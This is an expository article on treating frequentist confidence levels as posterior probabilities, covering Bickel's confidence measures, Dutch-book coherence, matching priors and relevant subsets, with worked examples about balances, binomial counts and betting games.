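# Frequentist confidence as posterior probability: coherence, expected loss and finite additivity

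## What do confidence, posterior probability and coherence mean?

A confidence interval is a range of values for an unknown quantity, computed from data by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If a 95% interval for an object's weight is 8.04 to 11.96 grams, people very often take it to mean that the weight has a 95% chance of lying in that range. Standard frequentist statistics, which ties probability to long-run frequency, counts this as a mistake. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), a survey, gives the usual rule that 95% of the intervals from many new samples will cover the true value, but nobody may claim a 95% probability that one particular interval does.

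Someone who has to act on the weight would like that forbidden probability. Bayesian statistics supplies one if the user states a probability distribution for the weight before seeing any data. Since 1930, several statisticians have tried to do without that step. One way is to combine the confidence intervals of every level, computed from the same data, into a probability distribution for the unknown quantity. David Bickel, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, calls this distribution a confidence measure. In *Coherent frequentism*, Bickel (2009) argued that decisions with the smallest average loss under this distribution are coherent, which means, roughly, that nobody can combine bets against the decision maker in a way that guarantees a win. The strength of this claim depends on which definition of "coherent" is used.

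### Why the standard account forbids the 95% reading

The prohibition goes back to Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s. His *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) defined probability as a ratio between the sizes of two sets of possible outcomes, and linked it to the frequencies observed when a random experiment is repeated many times. A constant has the same value in every outcome, so the probability that it lies between two given numbers is either one or zero, even if the constant is unknown. Neyman's examples were the thousandth decimal of π and the average income of people living in London in 1935. In his terms, it had no practical meaning to ask for the probability that this average lay between £100 and £300.

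The endpoints of a confidence interval, by contrast, are random until the sample is drawn, so the probability that they will enclose the constant is well defined, and the statistician can set it at 0.95 or 0.99. Once the sample is drawn, the endpoints are fixed numbers. Neyman considered the case where they are 1 and 2 and asked whether the true value then lies between them with the stated probability. The answer, he wrote, is "obviously in the negative".

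This follows from one definition of probability, but Neyman regarded several theories of probability as legitimate. He noted that under Harold Jeffreys's theory, which allows the use of earlier economic knowledge, the answer to the question about London incomes can be a fraction between 0 and 1.

People are also less strict in practice than the doctrine requires. Bickel points out that many who understand coverage well are still much more certain of an observed 99% interval than of a 50% interval from the same data. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) asks what number someone should report if they were scored on predicting whether a single interval has covered its target. The stated level is a natural forecast, but it cannot be right in every case. Some procedures occasionally return the whole real line, and then the sensible forecast is 1.

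### The definitions, with one measurement

Suppose an object of unknown weight θ lies on a balance, and the reading X follows a normal distribution centred on θ with a known standard deviation of 1 gram. The constant θ is the *parameter*. The *sampling model* is the family of distributions for X, one for each possible value of θ. The balance shows 10 grams.

Whatever the true weight, the error X − θ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so it falls between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 0.95. Rearranging the inequality puts θ in the middle:

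X − 1.96 ≤ θ ≤ X + 1.96, with probability 0.95 for every θ.

The interval from X − 1.96 to X + 1.96 is a 95% *confidence interval*, and the long-run proportion of readings for which it contains θ is its *coverage rate*. For the reading of 10, it runs from 8.04 to 11.96. An interval procedure is *valid* when its coverage rate is at least the stated level, *nonconservative* when the rate is at most that level, and *exact* when the two are equal, as they are here. Counts, such as the number of successes in twenty trials, usually do not allow exact intervals because they take only whole-number values.

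A *one-sided p-value* measures how surprising the reading would be under a particular weight. If θ were 9, a reading of 10 or more would have probability 0.16, so 0.16 is the p-value for testing θ = 9 against heavier weights. The p-value for θ = 8.355 is 0.05, and 8.355 is also the lower end of the one-sided 95% interval with no upper limit. These intervals and p-values carry the same information, so the distribution built from the intervals can also be obtained from the p-values.

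A Bayesian instead starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for θ that does not use the reading. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior density at each θ by the density of the observed reading under that θ, then rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The result is the *posterior*. If the prior is normal, centred on 8 grams with standard deviation 1, the posterior is normal with variance one half, centred on 9 grams, halfway between the prior's centre and the reading. It gives the interval from 8.04 to 11.96 a probability of about 91%. If the prior were centred on 6 grams instead, that probability would be about 48%.

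A flat prior, which gives equal weight to every point on the line, restores the 95%. It leads to a posterior centred on 10 with standard deviation 1, but its total mass is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution (statisticians call such a prior *improper*). *Inferential Models* (2026) notes that the confidence interval and the flat-prior Bayesian interval agree numerically for a normal mean. This agreement makes the normal mean a poor test of whether confidence and posterior probability are the same thing.

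### Two ways of averaging a loss

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an action is when the parameter θ has a given value. For example, if the action is announcing a weight a, the loss could be the squared error (θ − a)². Since θ is unknown, the decision maker has to average the loss over something.

*Expected posterior loss* is the loss averaged over the possible weights, with the reading fixed at 10. It doesn't depend on readings that the balance might have shown but did not. With the normal distribution centred on 10 with standard deviation 1, announcing *a* has expected posterior loss 1 + (*a* − 10)². The best announcement is 10, with an expected loss of 1, compared with 2 for announcing 9. With the Bayesian posterior centred on 9, the formula becomes ½ + (*a* − 9)², and the best announcement is 9.

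*Risk* is the average loss over the possible readings, with the true weight θ held fixed. Each rule for choosing what to announce from a reading has its own risk, which is a function of θ. Announcing the reading itself has risk 1 at every weight. The Bayesian announces the midpoint between the reading and 8. Halving the reading cuts the variance to ¼, but it also pulls the announcement toward 8, so the risk is ¼ + ¼(θ − 8)². This is 0.25 if the object weighs 8 grams, 1.25 if it weighs 10, and 4.25 if it weighs 12. The midpoint rule has the lower risk only when the true weight is within 1.73 grams of 8.

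If we announce the reading as the weight, the expected posterior loss under the distribution centred on 10 is 1, and the risk is also 1. The two averages are equal because the normal model is symmetric in the reading and the weight, and this makes them easy to confuse. An action can have the smallest expected posterior loss under some distribution even though the rule that produced it has a large average loss over repeated samples at some values of θ. Bickel's argument about coherent decisions concerns expected posterior loss.

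### Odds, Dutch books and the several meanings of coherence

A probability can be treated as a price when someone has to bet on it. Someone who regards 19:1 as fair odds that the weight lies in the observed interval also regards 95 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it does, and is willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. In general, a probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p.

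Suppose an agent, the person who sets the prices, values the ticket "between 8.04 and 11.96 grams" at 95 cents and the ticket "outside that range" at 10 cents. An opponent sells the agent both tickets for $1.05. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent collects $1 and loses 5 cents whatever the object weighs. If the second ticket were priced at 2 cents, the opponent would buy both for 97 cents and gain 3 cents for certain. A set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee the agent a loss is called a *Dutch book*. Bickel (2012), in *Coherent Frequentism*, the journal version of the 2009 preprint, uses the term in this sense.

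Prices of 95 and 5 cents avoid a Dutch book, but so do prices of 60 and 40 cents. Avoiding a Dutch book shows only that an agent's prices are consistent with each other, not that they fit the evidence. An argument that confidence levels make *good* odds therefore needs more than coherence.

This freedom at one time, for one observed data set, is *static coherence*. Statisticians and philosophers use the word "coherence" for other things as well:

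- Some mean agreement with the axioms of expected utility, such as those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern or of Leonard Savage. Bickel claims this for decisions based on a single confidence measure.
- Others look at how prices change over time. An opponent who knows in advance how the agent will revise its odds on seeing new data can sometimes arrange a sure gain across the two dates. Bickel grants that such arguments exist and considers them much weaker than those about a single date.
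- David Heath and William Sudderth put the whole rule from data to odds to the test. Their opponent sees the data and then chooses the bets. The rule is coherent if no finite betting scheme of this kind has expected winnings above some fixed positive amount at every parameter value.

The meaning of "Dutch book" also depends on the betting game. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (2021) considers an opponent who notices some feature of the data for which the coverage rate differs from the stated level. It argues that this opponent can build a Dutch book against anyone who still prices the interval at its overall rate. A set of prices can therefore pass Bickel's test and fail this one, so the two papers need not contradict each other.

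### From fiducial probability to confidence as a guide to action

The British statistician R. A. Fisher introduced the idea of getting probabilities for a parameter without a prior. In *Inverse Probability*, Fisher (1930) attacked the habit of expressing ignorance by a flat prior. The choice of scale is arbitrary, and if all values of a parameter are equally probable, the values of its square, for instance, are not. His alternative used only the sampling distribution of an estimate. In his example, four pairs of observations have a correlation of 0.99. If the true correlation were below 0.765, a sample correlation this high would occur at most once in twenty trials, and "in this sense" the true correlation has a 1 in 20 probability of being less than 0.765. Fisher called such probabilities *fiducial*. He recognized that some prior might give 10% instead of 5%, but he saw no conflict, because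 the Bayesian figure refers only to samples with a correlation of exactly 0.99 and the fiducial figure refers to all samples.

Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, calls fiducial inference Fisher's "one great failure" and describes this early version as virtually indistinguishable from Neyman's later theory. Fisher then tried to extend it to several parameters, was criticised, and moved toward probabilities conditional on the observed sample. In 1956 he based his argument on the claim that nobody could recognise a subset of samples with a different coverage rate. Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen showed in 1963 that the intuition behind this claim was false.

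Neyman's intervals meanwhile became standard, and statisticians normally gave one interval at a level chosen in advance. Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, thought a single interval left out information. When a normal mean has the 95% interval x ± 1.96, there is a sense in which the mean is likely to be near the middle and rather unlikely to be near the ends. Fisher's method expressed this because it gave a whole distribution. Cox saw the difference as largely one of presentation, since in simple cases a statistician could consider the intervals of all levels together and speak of a "confidence distribution". He wanted it for inference, which he separated from decision. He thought it irrational to act without weighing prior information and the consequences of mistakes.

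The proposal drew little attention for decades. *Confidence distribution (CD)* (2007) suggests that this was because it was associated with what many called Fisher's biggest blunder and because statisticians had not seriously looked at what such distributions could do. Interest had begun to revive by then, with work by Bradley Efron in the 1990s and by Tore Schweder and Nils Lid Hjort from 2002. *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"* (2012) objects, as Neyman did, that a probability distribution on a fixed parameter makes no sense for a frequentist. *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2012) avoids this objection by treating the confidence distribution, like a point estimate, as an estimate whose merits lie in its behaviour over repeated samples, but one that has the form of a distribution.

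That defence is of limited use to someone who wants to bet on the distribution or minimise a loss under it. Bickel takes this further step in a 2009 preprint and a 2012 paper, treating confidence levels as an agent's betting prices and the confidence measure as a posterior in its own right. The preprint also connects the confidence measure with finitely additive probability, which need add only over finitely many disjoint events. For Bickel, a 95% interval justifies 95% certainty in the single case only if 19:1 odds are approximately fair given the available information. Bickel accepts that this excludes intervals that are very conservative or pathological, or that leave out substantial relevant information.

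## How do confidence intervals become a probability distribution for the parameter?

Suppose a laboratory weighs nine objects on both its old and new balances to find out whether the new one reads heavier. The nine differences, new minus old, have a mean of 1.2 grams and a standard deviation of 1.5 grams. The parameter θ is the long-run average difference, and the sampling model treats the nine differences as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean θ. This time the standard deviation of that distribution is unknown. It is a *nuisance parameter*, an unknown quantity in the model that is not what the laboratory wants to learn about.

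Confidence intervals for θ then come from Student's t distribution, which looks like the normal but has heavier tails because the standard deviation is only an estimate. Nine observations call for the version with 8 degrees of freedom. The standard error of the mean is 1.5/√9 = 0.5, so the upper limit of a one-sided interval is 1.2 plus 0.5 times the matching percentage point of the t distribution:

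| Coverage rate of "θ is at most u" | Upper limit u (grams) |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.047 |
| 5% | 0.270 |
| 25% | 0.847 |
| 50% | 1.200 |
| 75% | 1.553 |
| 95% | 2.130 |
| 97.5% | 2.353 |

The seven intervals in the table also give a way to spread probability along the line: 5% below 0.270, another 20% between 0.270 and 0.847, another 25% between 0.847 and 1.2, and so on. Doing this for every level gives the distribution of 1.2 + 0.5T, where T follows Student's t with 8 degrees of freedom. This is the confidence measure for the nine differences. In *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, Schweder and Hjort (2002) agree with Cox that the whole distribution is more informative than a single interval.

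### The significance function

Bickel (2017), in *A frequentist framework of inductive reasoning*, builds the measure from a *significance function* F. Given a data set x and a candidate value θ, it returns a number F_x(θ) between 0 and 1. For the balances, F_x(θ) is the probability that T is below (θ − 1.2)/0.5. The function has to meet two requirements:

- With the data fixed, F_x is a cumulative distribution function in θ. It rises from 0 to 1 as θ increases.
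- With θ fixed at its true value and the data random, F_X(θ) is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. It falls below α with probability α, for every α and whatever the values of θ and the nuisance parameters.

The confidence measure, written P^x, is the probability distribution whose cumulative distribution function is F_x. (Many statisticians call F itself the "confidence distribution".) Any function that rises from 0 to 1 would define some distribution for θ, but the uniformity requirement ties P^x to repeated sampling.

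The t distribution meets this requirement because the ratio (θ − sample mean)/(standard error) is a *pivot*, meaning that its distribution is the same whatever θ and the true standard deviation are. A continuous random quantity falls in the lowest 5% of its own distribution 5% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage, so applying the pivot's distribution function to the pivot gives a uniformly distributed result. Hjort and Schweder (2017), in *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*, present a general recipe that consists of finding a pivot that increases with the parameter and then applying the pivot's distribution function to it.

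We can construct a confidence distribution without finding a pivot when the model has a single parameter θ, the data are continuous, and larger values of θ make larger readings more likely. The probability of a reading at least as large as the observed one, as a function of θ, is then a significance function, provided it runs from 0 to 1. *Conditional fiducial models* (2017) proves that the resulting confidence distribution is exact.

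### Why interval probabilities equal coverage rates

Two tail probabilities, α₁ and α₂, that add up to less than 1 define an interval from the point where F_x equals α₁ to the point where F_x equals 1 − α₂. The confidence measure gives this interval probability (1 − α₂) − α₁ because F_x is the measure's distribution function.

To find the coverage rate, let the data vary and hold θ at its true value. Since F_X increases with the parameter, the interval contains θ exactly when F_X(θ) lies between α₁ and 1 − α₂. A uniform quantity lies there with probability 1 − α₁ − α₂. The two results are the same:

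P^x(interval computed from x) = 1 − α₁ − α₂ = P_θ(the random interval contains θ).

With 0.025 in each tail, the nine differences give a 95% interval from 0.047 to 2.353 grams. We can also start with a hypothesis and find its confidence level. Since F_x(0) = 0.022, the hypothesis that the new balance reads heavier, θ > 0, has level 1 − 0.022 = 0.978. The hypothesis that θ is between 0.5 and 2 has level F_x(2) − F_x(0.5) = 0.926 − 0.100 = 0.826.

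When we start with the hypothesis, we choose the procedure that the coverage rate refers to only after seeing the data. The 82.6% rate belongs to a procedure that always reports the interval from the 10.0% point to the 92.6% point of the confidence measure. That interval is 0.5 to 2 for these nine differences, but another sample would give different endpoints, and nobody would have picked those percentages in advance. The proof links the confidence level to the coverage rate of this procedure, and we need a further argument to show that 0.826 is a fair price for a bet.

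The data alone do not determine the measure. A statistician who applied the t formula to only the first five of the nine differences would also meet both requirements but would get a different distribution. *Confidence distribution (CD)* ranks these distributions by precision. One is more precise than another if, over repeated samples, it tends to put less probability beyond any given distance on either side of the true value. If the one-sided p-values come from the most powerful unbiased tests, the resulting distribution is at least as precise as every other exact one. The t distribution based on all nine differences meets this condition.

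### Building the measure from nested sets

Bickel also gives a more general construction that starts from sets rather than from a function. A *set estimator* takes the data and a level ρ and returns a set of parameter values. It is *nested* if the set for a higher level always contains the set for a lower one, starting with the empty set at level 0 and ending with all possible values at level 1. Each set must also belong to only one level. If a hypothesis is one of these sets, its confidence level is the level at which the estimator returns it.

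Hypotheses not of the form "at most u" get their levels by addition and subtraction. For example, the interval from 0.5 to 2 is what remains of "at most 2" after removing "at most 0.5", so its level is again 0.926 − 0.100 = 0.826.

The collection of intervals has to be rich enough to determine a whole distribution. Suppose the laboratory kept only the usual two-sided intervals, all centred on 1.2. Combining and subtracting them produces only sets symmetric around 1.2, so they would determine the probability that θ is within a gram of 1.2, but not the probability that θ is positive. The one-sided intervals determine both because they separate any two values.

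The advantage of starting from sets is that the measure can come from an inexact procedure. Bickel calls the measure valid if the procedure covers the parameter too often and nonconservative if it covers the parameter too rarely.

### Counts give two measures instead of one

Suppose a treatment succeeds in 7 of 10 patients, and θ is now the probability of success. The number of successes X can take only eleven values, so no function of X and θ can be uniform at a fixed θ.

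A 95% upper limit for θ may not have a coverage rate of exactly 95%. One way to find the limit is to raise θ until the probability of *more than* x successes reaches 0.95. If the true θ is 0.5, this limit is too low only when there are 0 or 1 successes, so the coverage rate is 98.9%. Another way is to raise θ until the probability of *at least* x successes reaches 0.95. This gives a lower limit, which is also too low when there are 2 successes, so the rate drops straight from 98.9% to 94.5%. The "more than" procedure is valid for upper limits at every θ, but the "at least" procedure is nonconservative.

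Bickel keeps both. With 7 successes, the interval from 0 to 0.5 has these two levels:

- valid: the probability of more than 7 successes when θ = 0.5, which is 56/1024, or 0.055;
- nonconservative: the probability of at least 7 successes when θ = 0.5, which is 176/1024, or 0.172.

The hypothesis that the success probability is at most 0.5 therefore gets a range, 0.055 to 0.172, instead of one number. Bickel interprets the endpoints as an agent's buying and selling prices for a bet on the hypothesis. Choosing an action based on such a pair requires a separate decision rule.

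The width of the range is the probability of getting exactly 7 successes when θ = 0.5. Individual counts become less probable as the number of trials grows, so the range narrows. For the hypothesis that θ is at most 0.75, the width is 0.250 with 7 successes in 10 trials and 0.046 with 70 in 100.

The label *valid* refers to the upper-limit intervals that generated the measure, and not every probability in the measure is cautious. The opposite hypothesis, that θ is above 0.5, has the range 0.828 to 0.945, and the *valid* measure gives the higher figure because its probabilities must add up to 1. A valid procedure for lower limits would give only 0.828.

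The two measures can be averaged if a single number is needed. This gives 0.113 for "at most 0.5", the same as counting half the probability of the observed result. The average is an approximation, and its coverage rate may be above or below the stated level. Hjort and Schweder use this half-correction on six studies of heart-attack patients, some of whom received the drug lidocaine. Their combined distribution for the ratio of death rates has a point estimate of 1.73 and a 95% interval from 1.02 to 3.03. The hypothesis that lidocaine did not raise the death rate has a confidence level of 0.021.

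### Confidence levels and p-values

For a one-sided hypothesis, the confidence level equals the p-value. F_x(0) = 0.022, for example, is both the confidence level of θ ≤ 0 and the p-value of the one-sided t-test of that hypothesis. *p-Value as the Strength of Evidence Measured by Confidence Distribution* (2020) describes such a p-value as the tail mass of the confidence distribution.

For the point hypothesis θ = 0, the p-value and the confidence level differ. The two-sided p-value is twice the smaller tail probability, or 0.043. The confidence level is zero because a continuous distribution assigns zero probability to any single point. It would be zero even if the nine differences had averaged exactly 0, so it is not evidence about the balances. Bickel interprets the zero as reflecting a lack of prior information that singled out this value. If such information exists, Bickel would include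 it in the model by treating θ as random with a positive probability of being zero.

A single point has zero confidence only if it lies inside the parameter's range, and an endpoint can have positive confidence. Hjort and Schweder asked whether life expectancy has risen at the same rate in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Their parameter measures the spread between the three rates and cannot be negative, so "no difference" corresponds to zero, the lower end of its range. The confidence distribution puts a mass of 0.603 on zero for men and 0.021 for women.

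Often the question is whether θ is small enough to ignore, rather than exactly zero. Suppose the laboratory does not care about differences up to half a gram. The hypothesis that θ is between −0.5 and 0.5 has confidence level 0.095. Bickel defines the two-sided p-value of an interval as the largest p-value of any point in it, which here is 0.199, at 0.5. *Confidence distribution (CD)* proves that the confidence level never exceeds this p-value.

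Bickel then asks what happens to the confidence level as the sample grows. It converges in probability to 1 if the interval hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, on these conditions:

- θ is a single number, and its p-value function is exact.
- The one-sided tests behind that function are powerful in the limit, which means that they reject any given false value with a probability that approaches 1.
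- The true θ is not on the boundary of the hypothesis.

The confidence level of an interval from a to b is 1 minus two tail probabilities, the one below a and the one above b. These tails are one-sided p-values for a and b. If θ lies strictly between a and b, both endpoints are false values, so both p-values shrink to 0 as the sample grows, and the level goes to 1. If θ lies below a or above b, nearly all the probability ends up on that side of the interval, and the level goes to 0. For example, if the laboratory had 36 differences with the same mean and standard deviation, the level of "between 0.5 and 2" would rise from 0.826 to about 0.99.

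The boundary condition is necessary because, if the two balances agree exactly (θ = 0), the confidence level of θ > 0 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, no matter how many objects the laboratory weighs.

Bickel also claims that the two-sided p-value does not converge in this way, because its distribution approaches uniform when the hypothesis is true. This is right for a point hypothesis, and *Confidence distribution (CD)*, which Bickel cites for it, proves a version for finite sets of points. But the claim is wrong for an interval with the true value strictly inside. Under Bickel's definition, the p-value of an interval is 1 whenever the interval contains the median of the confidence measure, and in large samples the median is almost certain to be inside. So this p-value also goes to 1 when the interval hypothesis is true and to 0 when it is false.

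A better reason for preferring confidence levels as probabilities is that the levels for a hypothesis and its opposite add up to 1. For the nine differences, the hypothesis that θ is between 0.5 and 2 grams has a confidence level of 0.826 and its opposite has 0.174, whereas their p-values are 1 and 0.199. The p-value also doesn't reflect how much an interval contains. The hypothesis that θ is between 1.19 and 1.21 grams also has a p-value of 1, but its confidence level is only about 0.015.

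### When a prior gives the same answer

A *matching prior* is a prior whose posterior probabilities equal coverage rates. In a *location model*, where the reading is θ plus an error whose distribution does not depend on θ, the flat prior matches. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, shows this in one line. Let f be the density of the error and y the observed reading. Then

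∫ f(t − θ) dt over all t below y = ∫ f(y − a) da over all a above θ.

The left side is the probability of a reading below the observed one if θ is the true value. This is the confidence that the parameter exceeds θ. The right side is the flat-prior posterior probability that the parameter exceeds θ. Both equal the probability that the error is below y − θ.

A *scale* parameter, such as the mean lifetime in a simple model of component failures, multiplies the error instead of shifting it. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the matching prior is flat in log θ, or equivalently proportional to 1/θ. For a normal mean with unknown standard deviation σ, *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter* (2016) gives the matching prior as 1/σ, flat in the mean. A Bayesian who used this prior on the nine differences would get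 1.2 + 0.5T and report the same 0.978 and 0.826. *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (Taraldsen and Lindqvist, 2015) covers these cases with one theorem about models that have a group of symmetries, such as shifts and changes of scale. The matching prior is then the *right Haar prior*, a weighting derived from the symmetries. All the priors described here are improper.

Outside these models the match usually fails. Dennis Lindley proved in 1958 that, for one parameter and under smoothness conditions, a prior can reproduce the confidence distribution only if the data and the parameter can be transformed to give a location model. In Fraser's derivation, the prior weight at θ has to be proportional to the rate at which the observation y must move, as θ changes, to stay at the same quantile. In a location model, y moves exactly as far as θ, so the weight is constant. In a scale model, the rate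 is y/θ, and the constant factor y disappears when the posterior is rescaled. In other models, y does not factor out, so the prior would have to depend on the data.

For a concrete case, suppose a waiting time y has density θ²(1 + y)e^(−θy)/(1 + θ) for positive y and θ. Fraser's rule gives a prior weight proportional to

(1/θ) × [1 + y + 1/(1 + θ)].

The prior weight of θ = 1 must be 3.33 times that of θ = 3 if the observed time is 1, but 3.07 times if the observed time is 9. No prior fixed before the observation can satisfy both. *Safe Probability* (2016) notes that, outside location and scale families, the matching prior also changes with the sample size.

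Hjort and Schweder point out that a confidence distribution and a Bayesian posterior tend to be close when there are many data, and they mention a study of climate sensitivity in which the two were indistinguishable. But they also describe an economic model from Christopher Sims's Nobel lecture in which the two differ. One coefficient in the model cannot be negative. The confidence distribution puts probability 0.90 on zero, while Sims's posterior, from a flat prior, puts all its probability on positive values.

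Lindley took his theorem as evidence of a flaw in the confidence approach. Fraser considers it just as much evidence of a flaw in the Bayesian approach, since posterior probabilities from a conventional prior lose their coverage guarantee when the model is not a location model. *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference* (2014) argues that fiducial inference is not really free of priors. If some joint distribution for the data and θ agrees with both the sampling model and the fiducial distribution, then θ must be a location parameter with a flat prior, possibly after a transformation.

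That argument depends on its "if" condition. The construction from F_x uses the sampling distribution of the data for each θ without assuming a joint distribution, so a confidence measure can exist where no prior would produce it. Bickel accepts this consequence. According to Bickel, Lindley found the conditions under which confidence measures violate the Bayesian rule for updating on new data, a rule that static coherence does not require.

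## Do coverage rates give fair betting odds?

Suppose someone sells tickets for 95 cents each, and each ticket pays one dollar if a 95% confidence interval contains the true value. If the intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, the seller and the buyers break even in the long run. In this sense the coverage rate is a fair price, equivalent to odds of 19:1. It is less clear whether 95 cents is still fair for a particular interval once everyone has seen the data.

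According to Bickel, the argument that coverage rates give fair betting odds comes from the statisticians Oscar Kempthorne and Jack Kiefer, who used it in the 1970s to defend Neyman's approach. Kempthorne believed that the fair odds on an observed interval depend on the coverage rate, and that someone betting at those odds would do better than a "coherently wrong" Bayesian. Jerome Cornfield had already written such a bet as a loss function in 1969, though he also argued that non-Bayesian odds are incoherent.

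### A game with posted odds

Bickel extends the bet from one interval to every hypothesis. A statistician posts odds, and a client bets at those odds. The statistician computes some probability distribution for θ from the data and uses it to form sets of parameter values. Each set has an index B, a range of percentage points of that distribution. For example, the index from 0.025 to 0.975 gives the central 95% interval, and the index from 0 to 0.95 gives an interval with only an upper limit. The length of B is the set's level ρ, and the statistician will buy or sell a one-dollar ticket on the set for ρ dollars.

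The client knows the coverage rate c of the procedure behind each set and bets only if ρ differs from c. The statistician's losses are as follows, with gains shown as negative losses:

| Price and coverage rate | Client's bet | Loss if the set contains θ | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ above c | against the set | −(1 − ρ) | ρ |
| ρ below c | on the set | 1 − ρ | −ρ |
| ρ equal to c | none | 0 | 0 |

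When ρ is above c, the statistician's average loss is ρ(1 − c) − (1 − ρ)c, which simplifies to ρ − c. When ρ is below c, it is c − ρ. So the average loss is always |ρ − c|, the gap between the stated level and the coverage rate.

The *arbitrary-hypothesis risk* is the average loss on the index that is worst for the statistician:

R(θ) = the maximum over all B of |ρ − c|, with c calculated at θ.

A way of assigning probabilities is *minimax* if its largest risk over all parameter values is as small as possible. Bickel's theorem states that only confidence measures are minimax. The proof has three steps:

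1. The gap |ρ − c| is never negative, so no assignment can have a risk below 0.
2. Under a confidence measure, levels equal coverage rates. Then c = ρ for every index and every θ, and the risk is 0.
3. Let F_X be the cumulative distribution function of the statistician's distribution. The set with index B contains θ exactly when F_X(θ) lies in B. If the distribution is not a confidence measure, F_X(θ) is not uniform at some θ. Some index then has a coverage rate different from its length, and the client makes a profit on it.

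Bickel's own definition also allows other ways of attaching indices to sets and takes the smallest risk among them, separately for each θ. This is too lenient, because for any continuous distribution and any given θ, shifting the indices by an amount that depends on the data can make every coverage rate exact at that θ. Even a Bayesian with a badly chosen prior would then have zero risk, so the theorem needs the indices to be percentage points, as above.

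The client can exploit, for example, the Bayesian who weighed an object with a prior centred on 8 grams. The 95% posterior interval is the midpoint between the reading and 8, plus or minus 1.39 grams. Its coverage rate is 99.4% if the object weighs 8 grams, 78% if it weighs 10, and 11% if it weighs 12. At a price of 95 cents, the client gains an average of 4, 17 and 84 cents per ticket in these three cases. The Bayesian does not expect these losses against an opponent who lacks inside knowledge of the weight, because the interval's coverage rate averages 95% over the prior.

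### The client ignores the data

The theorem nearly restates the definition of a confidence measure. The risk measures the gap between levels and coverage rates, and a confidence measure is a distribution for which that gap is zero. The theorem's strength as an argument about betting therefore depends on how well the game matches the bets people face.

If the coverage rate varies with θ, the client still knows the rate at the true value, which no real opponent would know. But the rate is an average over all possible data, and the client decides whether to bet only by comparing ρ with this average. A client who also looked at the observed data could choose when to bet, and the theorem does not protect against that.

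This also explains why every confidence measure has zero risk, including the one that uses only five of the laboratory's nine weight differences. Someone who had seen all nine differences could find better prices, but the client in the game doesn't use them.

The client also has to choose an index and keep it while the data vary. The game therefore allows a bet on "between the 10.0% point and the 92.6% point" but not on "between 0.5 and 2 grams", even though the two intervals coincide for the nine observed differences. Bickel argues that if the odds are right for an interval with a predetermined level, coherence requires them to be right for a predetermined hypothesis too. This is sound for one data set, since two tickets that pay in the same cases should have the same price. But it assumes that 82.6 cents is still a fair price for the ticket on the percentage points once the data have been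 observed, and the theorem covers only the average over possible data.

### Relevant subsets

In 1959, Robert Buehler studied an opponent who does look at the data. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, retells the game with an example from particle physics. A quantity μ cannot be negative, but its measurement x can be, because x has a normal error with standard deviation 1. Peter reports the 95% upper limit x + 1.64 and offers to bet at 19:1 odds that μ is below it. Paula knows no more about μ than Peter, but she sees x before deciding whether to bet.

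If x is below −1.64, Peter's upper limit is negative and no possible value of μ lies below it. Paula wins every time if she bets only in these cases. If she instead bets whenever x is negative, she wins one bet in ten when μ = 0, because half of all measurements are then negative and 5% are below −1.64. For larger μ she wins more often. At 19:1, she needs to win only one bet in twenty to break even.

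The *bias* of a set of possible data is the coverage rate within that set minus the stated level. Paula looks for sets whose bias has the same sign for every parameter value. Buehler distinguished two grades of these, and G. K. Robinson's 1979 classification has a third:

- A *semi-relevant* subset has coverage above the stated level at every parameter value, or below it at every value. The gap may be arbitrarily small at some values.
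- In a *relevant* subset, the gap is at least some fixed positive amount at every value.
- A *super-relevant* betting scheme has average winnings per sample above a fixed positive amount at every value, counting the samples on which the opponent doesn't bet.

If μ could be any number, the set of negative measurements would be only semi-relevant. Peter's limit would fail in 5.9% of them at μ = −1 and in 5.01% at μ = −3, and the failure rate would always exceed 5% but could come as close to it as we like. Since μ cannot be negative, the failure rate is at least 10%, and the set is relevant. It is not super-relevant, because negative measurements become extremely rare when μ is large, and Paula then hardly ever gets to bet.

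Semi-relevant subsets are so common that Buehler called their absence "a very severe requirement indeed". Relevant subsets are a more serious problem, but the formal definition is easy to evade. Some physicists replaced negative upper limits with zero. The limit then always covers μ = 0, so no subset has coverage below 95% at *every* value of μ. Cousins thinks similar concerns remain.

### An interval worth more or less than 7/9

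*Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* has a smaller example in which the coverage rate is clearly the wrong price for a bet. The parameter θ is a whole number, and each of two independent observations is equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1. The interval runs from the smaller observation to the larger. It misses θ only if both observations are θ − 1 or both are θ + 1. These are two of the nine equally likely pairs, so the coverage rate is 7/9, or about 78%.

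Suppose the observations are 3 and 5. They can only be that far apart if θ = 4, so the interval certainly contains θ. If they are 3 and 4, θ must be one of those two numbers, so the interval again certainly contains it. But if both observations are 3, the interval is the single point 3, and θ could just as well be 2 or 4.

| Distance between observations | Share of samples | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|
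| 2 | 2/9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 1 |
| 0 | 3/9 | 1/3 |

At a price of 7/9 of a dollar, an opponent who sees the data buys a ticket whenever the observations differ, gaining 2/9 of a dollar each time, and sells one when they are equal, gaining 4/9 on average. The opponent's average gain is about 30 cents per sample for every θ. The client in Bickel's game would not bet at all, because the price equals the overall coverage rate.

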